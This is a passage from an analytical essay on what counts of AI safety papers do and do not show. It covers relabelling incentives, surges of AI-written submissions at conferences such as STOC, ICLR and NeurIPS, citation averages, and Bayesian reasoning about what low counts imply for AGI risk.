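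The pilot is part of a larger study that Navaie registered in advance, which will use two coders and a random sample of at least 30 papers from the same four areas. If none of 30 papers had independent verification, the upper limit would fall to 11.4%. Until that study is done, the ten papers support little more than the claim that authors do not routinely report outside checks. Navaie calls the pilot indicative and does not offer its percentages as estimates for the whole field, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the practice "cannot be common".

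### Why is a count small?

McLean and colleagues' total of 16 articles could mean that researchers had neglected the subject, that the subject was new, or that people were publishing on it elsewhere. Each explanation leads to a different prediction that researchers can check.

| Explanation | What else one would expect | Evidence for the 2020 count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Little work of any kind | Books, reports and blog posts were plentiful |
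| A new subject | Mostly recent papers | 12 of the 16 dated from 2017 or later |
| Work published elsewhere | Many more documents in a wider search | A 2015 survey listed 314 references, under a third of them journal articles |

The last explanation has the most support, and the second has some. A 2015 survey had 314 references, so it is hard to call the whole subject new in 2020, though journal research on it was mostly new. The explanations are also compatible. Researchers may have written a good deal about AGI in books and posts while neglecting the kinds of work that journals publish, such as studies with new data.

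"Neglect" can also mean less work than the problem deserves. Judging that requires an estimate of how much work the problem deserves, as well as a count of documents. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten might consider 45,000 papers far too few, while someone who thinks it is one in a million might consider 16 plenty.

### Why is a count growing?

A rising count has at least three possible sources. Researchers may be producing more results, they may be getting more papers out of each result, or they may be applying a popular label to work they would have done anyway. For a count that depends on a label, the relationship is

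papers counted = results × papers per result × share of papers that use the label.

Modest increases in all three factors can together produce a large increase in the count. If each rises by 65%, the count rises to about 4.5 times its earlier level (1.65³). Azmi and colleagues found an increase of about that size in documents that use the name "AI safety" or "safe AI", from 19 in 2018 to 86 in 2023. If all three factors had risen equally, the amount of new knowledge would have risen by 65% while the count rose by 353%.

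There is some evidence for each source, but nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. The spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback is real progress by most standards. Relabelling has certainly happened, for example when the term "AI alignment" spread to other kinds of work. As for papers per result, ICLR reported that some authors may have sent its 2026 conference several slightly different versions of the same paper without acknowledging the others.

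Reviewers could separate these effects by taking random samples of papers from an early year and a late one. They would group papers that report essentially the same result, then look for older papers that studied the same problems without using the label. This would take much more reading than a keyword search, and specialists would sometimes disagree about whether two results were the same.

### AI-written papers

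Counts used to give a rough idea of effort because writing a paper took a lot of work. Suppose that 100 papers each take one researcher a year. The next year there are 200 papers, but AI tools cut the time for half of them to a month each. The count has doubled, while the time people spent has risen by about 8%.

Something like this may be happening in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, even though the organisers had already limited authors to five submissions, made the papers public under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining each one. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies these rules by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It also reports that submissions rose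 by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences.

The increase is even larger at ICLR, one of the three conferences in the count of safety papers. According to STOC, submissions rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. They tripled from 2026 to 2027 even though ICLR had introduced a limit of 20 papers per author and stricter limits for newcomers. Anyone who extends the count of safety papers to 2027 will have to allow for this growth.

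ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine-learning papers came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. But it also describes "paper-shaped objects" that people can now generate with AI without being able to understand or check the main claims.

The most direct measurements come from NeurIPS, which in 2026 required authors to write their position papers largely themselves. Position papers argue for a view, so they resemble much of the writing on AI risk more closely than experimental papers do. NeurIPS (2026) ran the submissions through Pangram, a program that divides each paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flags those that look AI-generated.

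| Submissions to NeurIPS | At least half of passages flagged | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |

The organisers rejected 178 of the position papers outright and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence that they had followed the rules.

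The exact shares depend on the program's settings. When NeurIPS repeated the test on position papers using shorter passages of about 100 words, the share of papers with every passage flagged fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. But the program also misses more AI-written text when passages are shorter. In a test on ten papers written by ChatGPT, none had every passage flagged at that length. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is more trustworthy than either year's share, because the settings were the same in both years. A flag also indicates only who or what wrote the words, and a person may still have spent months on the research behind them.

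Most of the conference counts described earlier cover accepted papers, so peer review has removed some of the weak ones. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who qualified as a reviewer. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a qualified author. Preprints get much less screening, and ETO's corpus includes them.

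Attempts to limit AI-written papers can also distort counts. The Decoder reports that arXiv now asks for proof of acceptance before it takes review articles in computer science, after a surge of AI-written ones that were often little more than annotated bibliographies. In May 2026, arXiv also announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output without checking it, according to Maruccia (2026). A count of review articles on arXiv could therefore fall even if people were writing as many as before.

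Some of these papers may be good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI is more frequently doing almost all of the work behind results as good as those in papers at major theory conferences. Such papers add to knowledge, but counting them reveals very little about how many people work on a subject or how hard they work. A funder that used to count papers to judge how neglected a subject is would now do better to count researchers or funding.

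### Citations and labels

ETO found that AI safety papers had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general. The higher average may reflect influence, and influence on other fields is part of the definition of maturity, but a few highly cited papers could also account for it. If nine papers have three citations each and a tenth has 253, the average is 28 but the median is three. ETO's comparison does not include medians.

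The average also combines citations from inside and outside the field. The definition used by Keathley-Herring and colleagues requires other fields to cite the work, so a group of researchers who mostly cite one another could have a high average without meeting it. Keathley-Herring and colleagues treat citation averages as one of many possible measures. Because ETO's definition includes fairness, explainability and robustness, which have many ordinary uses, readers can infer almost nothing from an average of 28 about the influence of work on human extinction.

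Rewards can affect both how often papers are cited and how they are labelled. Navaie discusses what is often called Goodhart's law: people start to game a measure once something depends on it. If funders pay for safety research and companies gain a better reputation from it, a researcher working on robustness has a reason to put "safety" in the abstract. Doing so can raise the count of safety papers without making the research more useful.

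Researchers can also have an incentive to avoid the safety label. Under Navaie's proposed code, researchers who claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would have to arrange independent or adversarial checks, while those doing exploratory work would have lighter duties. Navaie recognises that a laboratory might understate its claims to avoid the checks, and suggests choosing claims for verification by lottery. There seem to be no figures on how often researchers add or avoid the label for such reasons.

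### What do low counts say about the risks themselves?

McLean and colleagues feared that policymakers would underestimate the danger of AGI if hardly any peer-reviewed research on it existed. Policymakers could naturally infer that scientists would publish more about the danger if they took it seriously.

In 2020, the risks of AGI were a marginal subject in journals, since very few articles dealt with them under that name. The low count doesn't show that scientists had considered the danger and dismissed it, because it would also be low if they had never considered it. Many who did take the danger seriously published elsewhere, and AI experts were prominent among those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A survey of a representative sample of scientists would be a much better test of what they believe.

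The number of papers has almost no bearing on whether the risks of AI catastrophe are real, but it can be evidence about some other dangers. A low count is evidence against a danger to the extent that a low count would be less likely if the danger were real. Doctors study the patients in an epidemic and publish papers about them, so if an epidemic were supposedly raging and nobody had published on it, that would be a good reason for doubt.

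Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that a low count of papers has a 90% chance of occurring if it is not. For the epidemic, the chance of a low count if the danger is real might be only 10%. A low count would then reduce the odds that the danger is real from 1:9 to 1:81, or a probability of about 1%. A future AI catastrophe has no cases to study yet, so the count depends mostly on funding, fashion and where people choose to publish. The chance of a low count might be 80% even if the danger is real, in which case a low count would reduce the probability only to about 9%. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds as long as a real AI danger would have had little effect on the number of papers by the time of the count.

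That condition may become less true as AI systems become more capable. If they begin to cause serious incidents, researchers will have something to investigate, and a continued lack of papers would then be stronger evidence about the field's maturity than it was in 2020.

A high count is not evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe either. Most of ETO's 45,000 papers are about other problems, and a popular topic attracts papers whether or not the worst fears about it are justified. The findings in papers can be evidence, however. Although Navaie warns against treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, a well-designed test that fails to find a dangerous ability is some evidence that a model lacks it, particularly if the same test finds the ability in models known to have it. One such test can be more informative than a hundred papers that repeat an old argument, even though it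 adds only one paper to the count.
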